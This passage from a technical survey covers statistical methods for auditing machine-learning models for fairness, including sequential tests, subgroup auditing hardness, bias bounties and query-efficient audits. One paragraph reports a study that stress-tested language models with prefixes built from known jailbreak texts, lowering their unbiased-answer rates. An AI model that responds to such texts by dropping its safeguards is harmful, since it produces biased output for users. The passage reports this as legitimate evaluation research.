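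The method can also correct for some unrepresentative samples. If the auditor knows that people from one region are half as likely to enter the sample as they should be, the auditor can give each decision about them double weight. The auditor must know the sampling probabilities, or at least limits on the error in them, and everyone in the population must have some chance of selection. If the sample contains none of the lender's branch applicants, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Larger weights also require smaller bets, which delays detection.

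If the model or the population changes during the audit, the limit on false alarms still applies as long as there is no gap at any time. The test will eventually detect a gap that appears and stays above some minimum size, but Chugg and colleagues do not guarantee that it will detect a gap that appears and later closes.

They tested the method on models trained on credit default, US census and health insurance data. All the models violated equal opportunity, by about 3 percentage points on the credit data and 6 on the insurance data. They compared the method with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a gap would arise by chance. Repeating a permutation test on each new batch produced far too many false alarms. Making each successive test stricter controlled the false alarms but delayed detection. At any given false alarm rate, the betting test almost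 always detected the unfair model soonest. On the insurance data, it was still faster than the stricter permutation tests even when its samples were skewed by region and theirs were representative.

### Monitoring many streams at once

A hospital might use one model on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal scans, and want an alarm if the model performs badly on any of them. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) run a separate betting game on each of k data streams and compare several ways to combine the results.

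The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, raises an alarm when the wealth in any one game reaches k/δ. It works well if one stream is faulty, but it does not use weak evidence spread over many streams. Multiplying the wealths uses all the evidence, but losses in many games may then outweigh gains in a few. The auditor can also average the wealths. A fourth test, which Bharti and colleagues call balanced, puts half the initial money on the average and half on the product.

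The table gives the leading terms of their upper bounds on the expected stopping time, for many streams and a very small δ.

| Test | One faulty stream | All streams faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/δ) + ln k | ln(1/δ) + ln k |
| Product | ln(1/δ) + k·ln k | (1/k)·ln(1/δ) |
| Average | ln(1/δ) + ln k | ln(1/δ) |
| Balanced | ln(1/δ) + ln k | (1/k)·ln(1/δ) |

The full bound includes a term that depends on the size of the fault and does not shrink as k grows, so the 1/k in the last column does not mean that an auditor with enough streams could stop almost at once.

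In simulations with 250 streams and δ = 0.01, the product test had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps when only a few streams were faulty, while the balanced test was nearly as fast as Bonferroni. When 75% of the streams were faulty, the product and balanced tests typically finished within about 50 steps, ahead of Bonferroni and the average. Bharti and colleagues found a similar pattern with ConceptCLIP, a medical image model. Its predictions were off by at least 5 percentage points on average in eight of ten groups of images, and the product and balanced tests detected this first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

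An alarm from the product or balanced test means that at least one stream is faulty, but not which one. The product test also requires independent streams. If the auditor monitors women and older women as two streams and uses the same applicants in both, one run of chance results counts twice and the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

### Testing whether similar people get similar decisions

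Individual fairness means that a model treats similar individuals alike, which equal group rates do not ensure. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, turn paired tests from social science into a statistical measure of it. The auditor decides which records count as similar, then calculates how much the model's error rate could rise if each person in the sample were replaced by a similar person with the same true outcome. If the model gives similar people the same prediction, the error rate can't rise.

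In their experiment, they trained models on ProPublica's COMPAS data to predict reoffending, and counted two people as similar only if they differed in nothing but race or gender. The measure then equals the share of people whom the model classified correctly but would have misclassified with another race or gender. For an ordinary logistic regression it was 6%, with a lower confidence limit of 5%. The researchers had set the acceptable limit at 3.65%, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of innocent people in American prisons, so the model failed. (They tested their own models, so the result does not measure bias in the COMPAS score itself.)

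Reweighting the training data to reduce group disparities made the result worse. Changing a person's race then changed the prediction 15% of the time, because the reweighted model relied heavily on race to equalise the groups.

The test needs only black-box access and labelled cases. But its confidence intervals are guaranteed to be valid only in the limit of a large sample, and Xue and colleagues prove this only for a finite set of possible records, so an auditor would have to divide income or age into bands. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) removed the restriction to finite sets in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*. Their method alters each record in small steps that increase the model's loss (a continuous measure of error) while keeping the record similar to the original, then compares the loss before and after. They allow an average increase of 25%, by analogy with the American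 four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

They applied the test to models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A standard neural network failed in all ten repetitions, even though its inputs did not include race or gender. A model trained for individual fairness passed every time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, was 76.5%, compared with 81.7% for the standard network.

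The auditor needs the model's gradients to find the steps. These show how small changes in the input affect the loss, and usually only the provider can compute them. The search may also miss the worst alterations. With a large sample, stopping the search early does not raise the chance of failing a fair model above the chosen limit, but Maity and colleagues cannot in general bound the chance of passing an unfair one. Both tests depend on the auditor's definition of similarity. If that definition leaves out a relevant difference between two people, the test can penalise a model for treating them differently with good reason.

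### Certificates for language models

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply random sampling to paired tests of language models. They start with prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. They add the same randomly generated prefix to each prompt, send the prompts to the model, and use an automatic detector to decide whether the replies differ in a biased way. From the results for 50 random prefixes, they compute a certificate, which is a Clopper–Pearson interval that bounds the probability of an unbiased result with 95% confidence.

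Some prefixes were random strings, and others were variations on known texts that people use to get around a model's safety training. On 250 prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without a prefix. With mixtures of the known texts, the bounds on that rate averaged 80% and 96%. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave unbiased answers 100% of the time without a prefix, but its bounds averaged 22% and 42% with the mixtures. A fixed set of ordinary prompts would have missed this weakness. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures do not describe current systems.

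Even if all 50 sampled results are unbiased, the lower bound on the unbiased share is only 93%, so as many as 7% of the prefixes might still produce biased replies. With 1,000 unbiased results, the lower bound would be 99.6%.

A certificate applies only to one set of prompts, with prefixes drawn from the distribution the auditor specified. It does not cover ordinary use or the worst possible prefix. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model can get a good certificate by declining to answer. Some differences between replies may also have nothing to do with the group. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that language models also react to harmless rewording, and uses paraphrased prompts as a baseline.

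The detector adds another source of error, since it agreed with human judgements of bias in 76% of cases. The certificate therefore bounds how often the detector finds no bias, which may differ considerably from how often a person would find none. More samples would narrow the interval but would not correct the detector's errors.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

Wrong labels distort every estimate in this section that depends on them. If 5% of the lender's repayment records are wrong at random, the model's measured error rate will approach 23.9% instead of the true 21% as the sample grows. Careful human labels are better but expensive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of automatic labels with a small number of trusted ones:

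estimate = average automatic label on the large sample − average of (automatic − human label) on the small sample.

For example, suppose a detector flags 30% of 20,000 replies as biased, and people check another 500. The detector wrongly flags 5% of these 500 and misses bias in 1%, so it overstates the rate by 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 26%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points at 95% confidence. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.8 points. Without the detector, the auditor would need about 1,500 human labels to get the smaller margin.

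The correction works because the auditor uses the 500 checked replies only to estimate the detector's average error, and a good detector's errors vary less from case to case than bias itself does. The resulting interval is valid even if the detector is bad, but it may be wide. If the detector disagreed with people in 24% of cases, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, the margin in this example would be 4.3 points, and the auditor would do better to ignore the detector. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this weakness by weighting the automatic labels according to how accurate they prove to be.

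The basic method requires both samples to come from the same distribution, and the detector must not have been trained on either. If people check only the replies that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The simplest intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so an auditor with only a few dozen human labels should use the finite-sample version that Angelopoulos and colleagues provide.

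*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to audits that can stop at any time. Several language models label the cases, and people check a randomised selection, between 5% and 15% in the experiments. The guarantee remained valid when all the language models shared the same bias, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of the cases. Inaccurate language models slow the audit, but its validity depends only on the random human checks. If the people checking overlook a kind of bias that the language models detect, the method will therefore treat the models' correct labels as mistakes and subtract them from the estimate.

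## Can an auditor check every subgroup at once?

Suppose a lender approves every Black man and every white woman who applies, and refuses all Black women and all white men. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
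| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can treat broad groups equally but discriminate against combinations of them, whether by design or by accident. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their introductory example, an auditor finds no gap between men and women or between Black and white applicants, even though the model discriminates against some combinations of gender and race.

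*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. The court did not allow them to sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge feared that the number of protected classes would multiply. Subgroups are difficult to audit because their number multiplies in the same way.

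An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every possible subgroup, because the people whom the lender refused are themselves a subgroup, with an approval rate of 0%. The auditor therefore has to choose a class of subgroups defined by attributes that exist before the decision. One natural class contains every combination of yes-or-no attributes, such as "female, over 60 and not married". Another contains the halfspaces, which are groups of people for whom a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off.

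### Measuring harm to a subgroup

Kearns and colleagues multiply the disparity a group suffers by the group's size:

violation = (group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate|.

In the table, Black women are 25% of applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the violation is 0.125. For the lender in the earlier sections, group B is half of the applicants and its approval rate is 30%, against 40% overall, so the violation is 0.05. A model passes the audit at level γ if no group in the class has a violation above γ. A second version of the measure compares false positive rates and calculates the group's share only among people whose true label is 0.

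The audit weights disparities by group size because an auditor with a fixed sample can estimate rates in small groups only roughly. But this weighting can hide large disparities in small groups. If the lender approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, the violation is only 0.005. With γ = 0.02 and an overall approval rate of 50%, no group smaller than 4% of the population can fail the audit. An auditor worried about a particular small minority should sample it separately.

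### How much data is enough?

The violation can also be written as the difference between two quantities:

|Pr(in group) × Pr(approved) − Pr(in group and approved)|.

If the auditor estimates each of these three probabilities to within ε/3, the estimated violation is within ε of the truth. A class of N groups involves 2N + 1 probabilities, since the overall approval rate is the same for all of them. Dividing the failure probability δ equally among them and applying Hoeffding's inequality gives

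n = (9/(2ε²))·ln((4N + 2)/δ).

The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3²⁰ groups, because a group's definition can require "yes" for an attribute, require "no" or ignore it. The table shows the sample size for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, and the time a computer would take to check every group at a generous rate of a billion groups a second.

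| Class of subgroups | Number of groups | Applicants needed | Time to check all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed group | 1 | about 54,000 | negligible |
| Combinations of 20 attributes | 3.5 billion | about 296,000 | 3.5 seconds |
| Combinations of 40 attributes | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 544,000 | 385 years |

Auditing 3.5 billion groups instead of one requires a sample less than six times as large. An auditor can therefore collect enough data, but searching through all the groups soon becomes impractical.

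A class of halfspaces contains infinitely many groups, so the sample size bound uses the class's VC dimension d instead of the logarithm of the number of groups. Kearns and colleagues show that a sample of order d/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For halfspaces over 18 attributes, d is 19. The required sample size does not depend on the audited model's complexity, as long as the model is fixed before the auditor draws the sample.

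### Confidence bounds for all groups together

Dividing δ equally among the groups is more cautious than necessary when the groups overlap. A sample that happens to make older women look badly treated will probably do the same for older married women, so the two estimates do not need separate allowances for sampling error. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) treats the audit as a problem of testing many hypotheses together and uses the bootstrap to account for the overlap.

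In a typical bootstrap of this kind, the auditor draws thousands of new samples from the original one, with replacement. For each new sample, the auditor calculates how many standard errors each group's estimate has moved from its original value, and records only the largest movement. The margin of error for every group is the value that 95% of these recorded movements stay below. For 1,000 unrelated groups, this margin is about 4 standard errors, compared with about 2 for a single group. If the groups overlap heavily, it is much closer to 2.

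The resulting intervals are simultaneous, meaning that the probability that all of them contain their true values is about 95%. The auditor can therefore pick out the worst group after seeing the results and report its interval, without holding back half of the data for a second measurement. The auditor can also certify every group whose whole interval lies within the permitted limit.

The bootstrap relies on large samples, so the stated probability is only approximate, and the approximation may be poor for groups with a handful of members. Finding the largest movement in each new sample also requires searching all the groups, even when the class is very large. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that methods of this sort measure the uncertainty but do not determine whether a provider should fix the model, monitor it or collect more data.

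### Why the worst subgroup is hard to find

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a harmed subgroup is equivalent to a well-studied problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learning algorithm receives labelled cases and a class of prediction rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the algorithm must find a rule that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means the algorithm cannot assume that the class contains a rule that fits the labels perfectly.

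In an audit, the labels are the model's own decisions, and each subgroup gives a rule for predicting them. Suppose the model approves half of all applicants, but only a quarter of a group that makes up 20% of them. The violation is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Now consider the rule "members are refused and everyone else is approved". It is right about the refused members, who are 15% of applicants, and about the approved non-members, who are 45%. Its accuracy is therefore 60%. Whenever the overall approval rate is 50%, the same calculation gives

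accuracy = 1/2 + 2 × violation.

(For a group that the model favours, the rule predicts approval for members and refusal for everyone else.)

An auditor with a good learning algorithm can therefore use it to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes. Any rule that beats a coin flip identifies a group with a violation. If the approval rate is 50% and no rule in the class beats a coin flip, no group in the class has a violation.

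The equivalence also works in reverse. Someone with a fast auditing method could solve a learning problem by presenting its labels as a model's decisions and using the group that the audit returns as a prediction rule. But learning theorists have strong evidence, based on standard assumptions, that no algorithm can weakly learn combinations of yes-or-no attributes, or halfspaces, in polynomial time on every distribution of data. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) If so, no polynomial-time auditor can succeed on every distribution either.

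This worst-case result shows that any given fast auditor fails on some distributions, but the lender's applicants may not come from one of them. Programmers routinely train accurate models on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues therefore use a heuristic, such as linear regression, in place of the missing algorithm. Because the equivalence holds separately for each distribution, a heuristic that learns well on the lender's data will also audit it well.

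They used this idea to train a model as well as to audit it. In each round, an auditor program runs a regression to look for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner program retrains the model with a penalty for that violation. They ran this on data about 1,994 American communities, training the model to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime. The subgroups were halfspaces over 18 attributes, mostly related to race, and the measure was the false positive rate.

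Always predicting low crime would have given an error rate of about 30%. The trained models ranged from an error rate of about 12% with a violation of 0.025 to about 21% with no violation. A violation of 0.025 could mean, for example, that a subgroup's low-crime communities made up 10% of all communities and had a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average. These are only the largest violations that the regression found, and a better search might have found a worse subgroup. The researchers also measured the violations on the training data.

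As with other heuristic searches, the auditor can confirm a reported group on fresh data, but a search that finds no group may have missed one. Hsu and colleagues consider using commercial optimisation software, which can in principle prove that no harmed group exists in a dataset. But they warn that such software is fast partly because it rounds numbers and takes shortcuts in the search, so it can wrongly report that there is no solution.

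### Groups under Gaussian features

The worst-case result leaves open whether auditing is easy when the data follow a convenient distribution. Hsu and colleagues assume that the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so each feature independently follows a bell curve centred on zero. They look for harmed groups among the homogeneous halfspaces, whose cut-off is zero. Under this distribution, every such group contains half of the population.

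Fast learning algorithms for this setting already existed, but they could not be used with the original equivalence. The equivalence yields only a rule slightly better than a coin flip, and the standard way to strengthen such a rule is to give some cases more weight, which makes the data no longer Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only groups of the same size. Among these groups, the violation changes in direct proportion to the accuracy of the matching prediction rule, whatever the overall approval rate. An algorithm that finds a nearly optimal rule therefore also finds a group with nearly the largest violation.

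The method returns a group whose disparity is within 2ε of the largest, with probability at least 1 − δ. For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, k. However, the number of cases it needs grows like k raised to a power that depends on 1/ε, and the theorem does not specify this power. If it were simply 1/ε, an audit with 20 features and ε = 0.1 would need 20¹⁰ cases, or about ten trillion. The result shows the problem is tractable in theory, but it does not give the lender's auditor a usable procedure.

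If the cut-off can take any value, the problem becomes hard even with Gaussian features. To prove this, Hsu and colleagues compare two imaginary models. One approves applicants at random, so no group has a violation. The other divides applicants into thin parallel stripes along a secret direction, then approves every other stripe and refuses the rest, with a little noise. A halfspace whose edge falls inside an approved stripe can contain slightly too many or too few approvals.

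An auditor who could efficiently distinguish these two models could also solve learning with errors, the problem of detecting a hidden pattern in noisy equations. Cryptographers widely believe that this problem has no efficient solution. If they are right, no polynomial-time auditor can be sure of finding a group whose violation is even a small fraction of the worst one. The task remains hard even if the auditor only has to decide whether a harmed group exists.

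*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to groups with a cut-off of zero. Gaussian data become sparser away from the centre, so if the stripe next to the centre is an approved one, that half of the population contains slightly more approvals than refusals. The result is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which is efficient only for a fixed tolerance. The new theorem rules out polynomial-time auditing when the tolerance shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log k) as the number of features, k, grows. This rate is very slow, as 1/√(log k) falls only by half between 10 features and 10,000.

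Real applicants' attributes do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and some, such as sex, cannot. Hsu and colleagues note that other researchers have developed tests for whether data have the properties these learning algorithms need. If the data pass the tests and the audit finds no harmed group, the guarantee holds without an untested assumption about the distribution. If the data fail, the auditor must rely on heuristics.

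### Calibration within every subgroup

The measures so far compare decisions between groups. For a model that gives scores, an auditor can instead check whether the scores mean the same thing in every subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this property multicalibration, and Kearns and colleagues describe it as the calibration counterpart of their own measure. It extends calibration from a few broad groups to every group in a large class.

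Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score of 0.8, and 800 of them repay. Across all these applicants, the model is perfectly calibrated at this score. But if 100 of them are older women and only 60 of those women repay, the score is 20 percentage points too high for older women and about 2 points too low for everyone else.

To audit for multicalibration, the auditor subtracts each applicant's score from their outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Among applicants with the same score, the auditor then searches for a subgroup whose average difference is not close to zero. This is again a learning problem, because any subgroup that helps predict the differences reveals a miscalibration, so it is just as hard in the worst case. The audit also requires repayment outcomes, which the lender does not have for people it refused.

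If the auditor finds such a group, the provider can correct the scores. In the example, it would lower the older women's scores from 0.8 to 0.6. Correcting the scores of a share μ of the population by Δ reduces the model's average squared error by μΔ². If every correction affects at least 1% of applicants and moves their scores by at least 0.1, each one reduces the error by at least 0.0001. The average squared error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so the process ends after at most 10,000 corrections.

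Each correction also makes the model more accurate, which is unusual for a fairness requirement. Unlike demographic parity, multicalibration always allows the ideal score, which equals each person's true chance of repayment. However, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that a multicalibrated score will generally still fail at least one of the balance conditions.

### Paying people to find subgroups

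If no algorithm can search every subgroup, a provider might invite other people to help. Software companies already pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. In 2021, Twitter ran a week-long contest to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, where people judged written entries. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a version in which a program checks the entries.

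Each participant submits a subgroup and a new model that makes fewer errors on it. The new model is necessary because some groups are hard to predict. For example, a face recognition system will always do worse on partly covered faces, so a high error rate there does not prove that a better model is possible. The program accepts an entry if the group is large enough and the new model beats the old one by a sufficient margin on data that the participants have not seen. It then uses the new model for members of the group and keeps the old one for everyone else.

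Suppose a participant finds a group that makes up 5% of the lender's applicants, and submits a model that reduces the group's error rate from 40% to 30%. The overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 10 points, from 21% to 20.5%. The lender could accept at most 42 improvements of this size before the error rate reached zero, so it can limit the total prize money in advance. A later entry may overlap with an earlier group and undo some of that group's gains. The program keeps earlier versions of the model so that it can return to one of them for a group whose error rate would otherwise rise by more than a small amount.

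Participants could eventually tailor their entries to the hidden data by submitting many variations and seeing which succeed. Cen and Alur describe this problem of reused data, and the program uses statistical techniques designed for repeated testing to limit it.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the process ends either with the best possible model or with one that the participants cannot improve. In the second case, the conclusion depends on who took part, as it does in red teaming. The method also cannot detect a group on which the model performs well only because the data contain unrepresentative members of it, or a group that the provider could serve better by collecting different features. But if many capable participants fail to reduce a group's high error rate, the provider has a reason to collect better data about that group. The researchers tested the method on American census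 data and held a trial bounty in an undergraduate class.

### Bias probes for several groups

A provider may not want to reveal so many decisions that an auditor, or a crowd of participants, could copy its model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study audits that reveal only comparisons. They estimate the largest difference in approval rates between any two of a fixed number of non-overlapping groups, such as the four in the opening table. Unlike the methods above, theirs does not search for new subgroups, so the auditor must list the intersections in advance.

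In each query, the auditor submits one person from every group. The provider returns only the difference between the decisions for each pair of people, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference between two groups equals the gap between their approval rates, however the auditor matches their members. For the lender, this gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

A bias probe is a function that predicts these differences. The auditor starts with a class of possible probes, which must contain the correct one, and discards those whose predictions don't match the provider's answers. It submits a new set of people only if the remaining probes make different predictions about them. At the end, any remaining probe predicts the provider's answers correctly on all but a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimated gap between two groups is then off by at most 2ε.

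The auditor can also use the probe to find where the gap is largest, for example among people with low incomes. Finding a larger gap there does not prove that income causes it.

The number of queries an auditor needs depends on two properties of the class of probes. One is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, which plays a similar role to the VC dimension for functions with more than two outputs. The other is the multi-star number, which is defined by comparing one probe in the class with the others. It is the size of the largest set of queries such that, for each query in the set, some other probe disagrees with the first on that query and on no other query in the set. The auditor may have to check each of these queries separately, so a large multi-star number can mean many queries.

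For two groups, suppose the dimension is 10, the multi-star number is 20 and δ = 0.05. Ignoring a constant factor, the upper bound is about 190 queries for ε = 0.01 and about 270 for ε = 0.001. With random sampling, the same tenfold reduction in the tolerance ε would multiply the number of cases needed by 100. But this advantage depends on knowing a suitable class of probes. If the multi-star number is very large, the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

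Ajarra and Basu also prove that it is computationally hard, in the worst case, to choose a small set of comparisons that would identify the provider's model from a list of candidates. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately while several candidate models remained consistent with the answers. The protection is only partial, though, because an answer of 1 or −1 reveals the lender's decisions on both people. At the lender's approval rates, half of all random pairs would give such an answer. An answer of 0 shows only that the lender approved both people or refused both.

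Another version of the method tolerates some false answers. The auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common answer. If the provider falsifies each answer with probability at most p, and similar queries have different true answers with probability at most ρ, the chance of a misleading answer is at most β = p + ρ − pρ. The method works if β is below 1/2, and the number of repetitions grows with 1/(1 − 2β)². With p = 0.2, ρ = 0.05 and 200 original queries, the auditor would need 67 repetitions of each, or 13,400 queries in total. The limit on p must hold for every query, whatever the provider has seen before. A provider that always lied about one kind of applicant would violate this assumption, and repeating the query would not correct the false answers.

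## Do chosen queries need fewer answers than random ones?

Suppose the lender's auditor lists 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, in order of income, and knows that the model approves everyone above some cut-off. The auditor first asks about the person in the middle. If the model approves that person, the cut-off is lower down the list; otherwise it is higher up. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so this binary search finds the cut-off among its 1,001 possible positions in at most 10 queries. The auditor then knows all 1,000 decisions and can calculate the demographic parity gap exactly. A list of a million applicants would take 20 queries. Random sampling from such a list could take 1,476 applicants per group to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points.

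The reduction in queries depends on knowing the hypothesis class (cut-offs on income) and the audit distribution (who is on the list, and in which group). Suppose the lender also refuses 100 members of group B because of their postcodes, even though they earn more than the cut-off. Ten queries could easily miss all of them, and the auditor would then overstate group B's approval rate by 20 percentage points.

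Yan and Zhang make the same two assumptions in a general theory of chosen queries. The lender's answers are scarce, but the auditor can calculate the gap of any given model, for example from a large supply of applicants' records without decisions.

### Accurate estimates and manipulation-proof ones

A direct estimate has to be within ε of the gap only for the model that answered the queries, while a manipulation-proof estimate has to be within ε of the gap for every model in the class that fits the answers. These models form the version space, which shrinks as answers come in. Once the largest and smallest gaps in the version space differ by at most 2ε, the auditor can report their midpoint as a manipulation-proof estimate.

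A random sample can give an accurate estimate that is not manipulation-proof. In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, the lender refuses everyone in group B, group A has 800 applicants, and the class contains every possible pattern of decisions about them. The auditor queries 400 members of group A at random and finds that the lender approves 200. Fewer than 1% of such samples give an estimate more than 5 points from the true gap. But the lender could switch to a model that gives the same 400 answers and approves any number of the other 400 applicants, so the gap could then be anything from 25 to 75 points. To get a manipulation-proof estimate with a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor would have to query 720 of the 800.

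The smaller number of answers is enough only if the auditor chooses people at random. Suppose the auditor instead picks 400 people by a fixed rule, and the lender refuses them all. Both a model that refuses everyone and a model that approves exactly the other 400 would give these answers. The auditor would query the same people and report the same estimate for both models, although their gaps differ by 50 points. With random choice, the auditor would almost certainly find some of the second model's 400 approvals.

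### The best next question

Yan and Zhang define the cost of a version space V as the number of further queries the auditor needs in the worst case:

- Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps of the models in V differ by at most 2ε.
- Otherwise, Cost(V) = 1 + min over queries x of max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x).

The definition describes a game in which the auditor picks the query that minimises the number of queries still needed, and an opponent picks the answer that maximises it. At least one model in the class must fit all the answers given so far.

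The number of queries needed depends on the gap as well as on the class. If the 1,000 applicants alternate between the groups in order of income, every cut-off approves nearly equal numbers from each group. The gap is then at most 0.2 points, so the auditor needs no queries for a tolerance of 5 points. If everyone in group A earns more than everyone in group B, the gap can be anything from zero to 100 points, and the auditor needs 5 queries. Finding the exact cut-off would take 10, but the auditor can stop while several cut-offs remain possible.

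An auditor who always picks the query that minimizes the worst-case number of queries still needed never uses more than Cost(H) queries, where H is the whole class of models. No deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer. If one stopped too early, two models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε would fit the answers, and any estimate would be more than ε from the gap of one of them.

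The best query is very hard to compute. Yan and Zhang show this by relating it to the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Suppose the lender refuses every applicant the auditor asks about. To confirm that it refuses everyone, the auditor needs a list of queries on which every other model in the class would have approved at least one person. Each query covers the models it would rule out, so the shortest audit is the smallest cover. An efficient way to approximate the length of the shortest audit, even to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H|, where |H| is the number of models, would give a surprisingly fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

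### Comparison with random sampling and active learning

Yan and Zhang prove that the optimal number of queries is at most a constant times (1/ε²)·ln|H|. A random sample of this size is accurate for every model in the class at once with probability at least one half, so at least one such list of cases must exist. An auditor who finds one can use it without further randomness. All models that match the answers on the list produce the same estimate, so the estimate is also manipulation-proof. This protection accounts for the extra factor of ln|H| compared with ordinary random sampling.

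Another approach is active learning, in which the auditor chooses queries to build an approximate copy of the model, then calculates the copy's gap. If the copy disagrees with the model on a fraction α of cases, its gap is off by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. With equal groups, a copy that agrees with the model on 97.5% of cases gives the gap to within 5 points. If one group is only 2% of the population, the copy must agree on 99.9% of cases to guarantee the same accuracy.

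Yan and Zhang also use a comparison with a standard active learning method to bound the number of queries by a constant times θ·ln|H|·ln(1/ε). The disagreement coefficient θ measures how widely disagreements among nearly identical models are spread over the population. It is about 2 for cut-offs on income, because nearby cut-offs disagree only about people with incomes near them. For 1,001 cut-offs and ε = 0.01, the active learning bound is about 64 queries and the sampling bound about 69,000, ignoring constant factors. Binary search needs only 10. The advantage over sampling can disappear in less orderly classes, where θ may be as large as 1/ε.

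### Linear models with Gaussian groups

Yan and Zhang determine the optimal number of queries, up to logarithmic factors, for auditing linear classifiers when each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution that the auditor knows. The auditor first rescales the features so that the group follows a standard Gaussian in every direction. The approval rate then depends only on whether the model approves the average applicant and how far that applicant is from the decision boundary.

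To find this distance, the auditor varies one feature at a time and uses binary search to find where the decision changes. If the changes occur at m₁, m₂ and so on, the distance is

r = 1/√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + …).

For example, if there are two features and the decision changes at 0.6 on one and 0.8 on the other, the distance is 0.48. If the lender refuses the average applicant, the group's approval rate is the share of a bell curve more than 0.48 standard deviations above its mean, or about 32%. The auditor repeats this for the other group and subtracts one rate from the other.

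With d features, the procedure takes on the order of d·ln(d/ε) queries. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 150, compared with 10,000 for random sampling, ignoring constants in both cases. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.05, random sampling needs only about 400 queries, far fewer than the procedure. Yan and Zhang prove that no method can use far fewer queries than the smaller of d and 1/ε². The procedure also requires querying the lender's model about artificial applicants, some with extreme features that no real person would have.

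A similar limit applies to every hypothesis class with a VC dimension d of at least 1,600. For any method that uses fewer than about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, there is some distribution and some model in the class for which the estimate is off by more than ε with probability above 1/8. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 1/ε² for any practical tolerance, so knowing only that the model is such a network does not let an auditor use far fewer queries than random sampling in the worst case. Chosen queries could still help with a particular network and population, but the auditor would need another reason to expect that.

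### A more practical algorithm

Since the optimal method is intractable, Yan and Zhang also give a randomised one that uses ordinary learning programs:

1. A learning program guesses the lender's model from the answers so far.
2. The auditor builds a list of test cases for this guess. An optimiser looks for two models that agree with the guess on the whole list but have gaps more than 2ε apart. The auditor adds cases on which at least one of the two differs from the guess, and repeats the search until no such pair remains.
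3. The auditor submits the list to the lender. If every answer matches the guess, all the models that still fit have nearly the same gap, and the auditor reports the midpoint.
4. If an answer differs, the learning program uses it to make a new guess.

If the learning program makes at most M wrong guesses, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of queries is at most a constant times Cost(H)·M·log(|H|M/δ)·log|X|, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Chance affects only the number of queries, and the final estimate is always within ε provided the optimiser finds the largest and smallest gaps.

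Yan and Zhang tested the algorithm on logistic regression models trained on the COMPAS data and on student performance data, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. They compared it with random sampling and active learning. At every budget, the algorithm left the smallest difference between the largest and smallest gaps in the version space, so it gave the best protection against manipulation. On accuracy, either the algorithm or active learning usually beat random sampling, but which one did so varied with the budget.

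### Auditing without a known class

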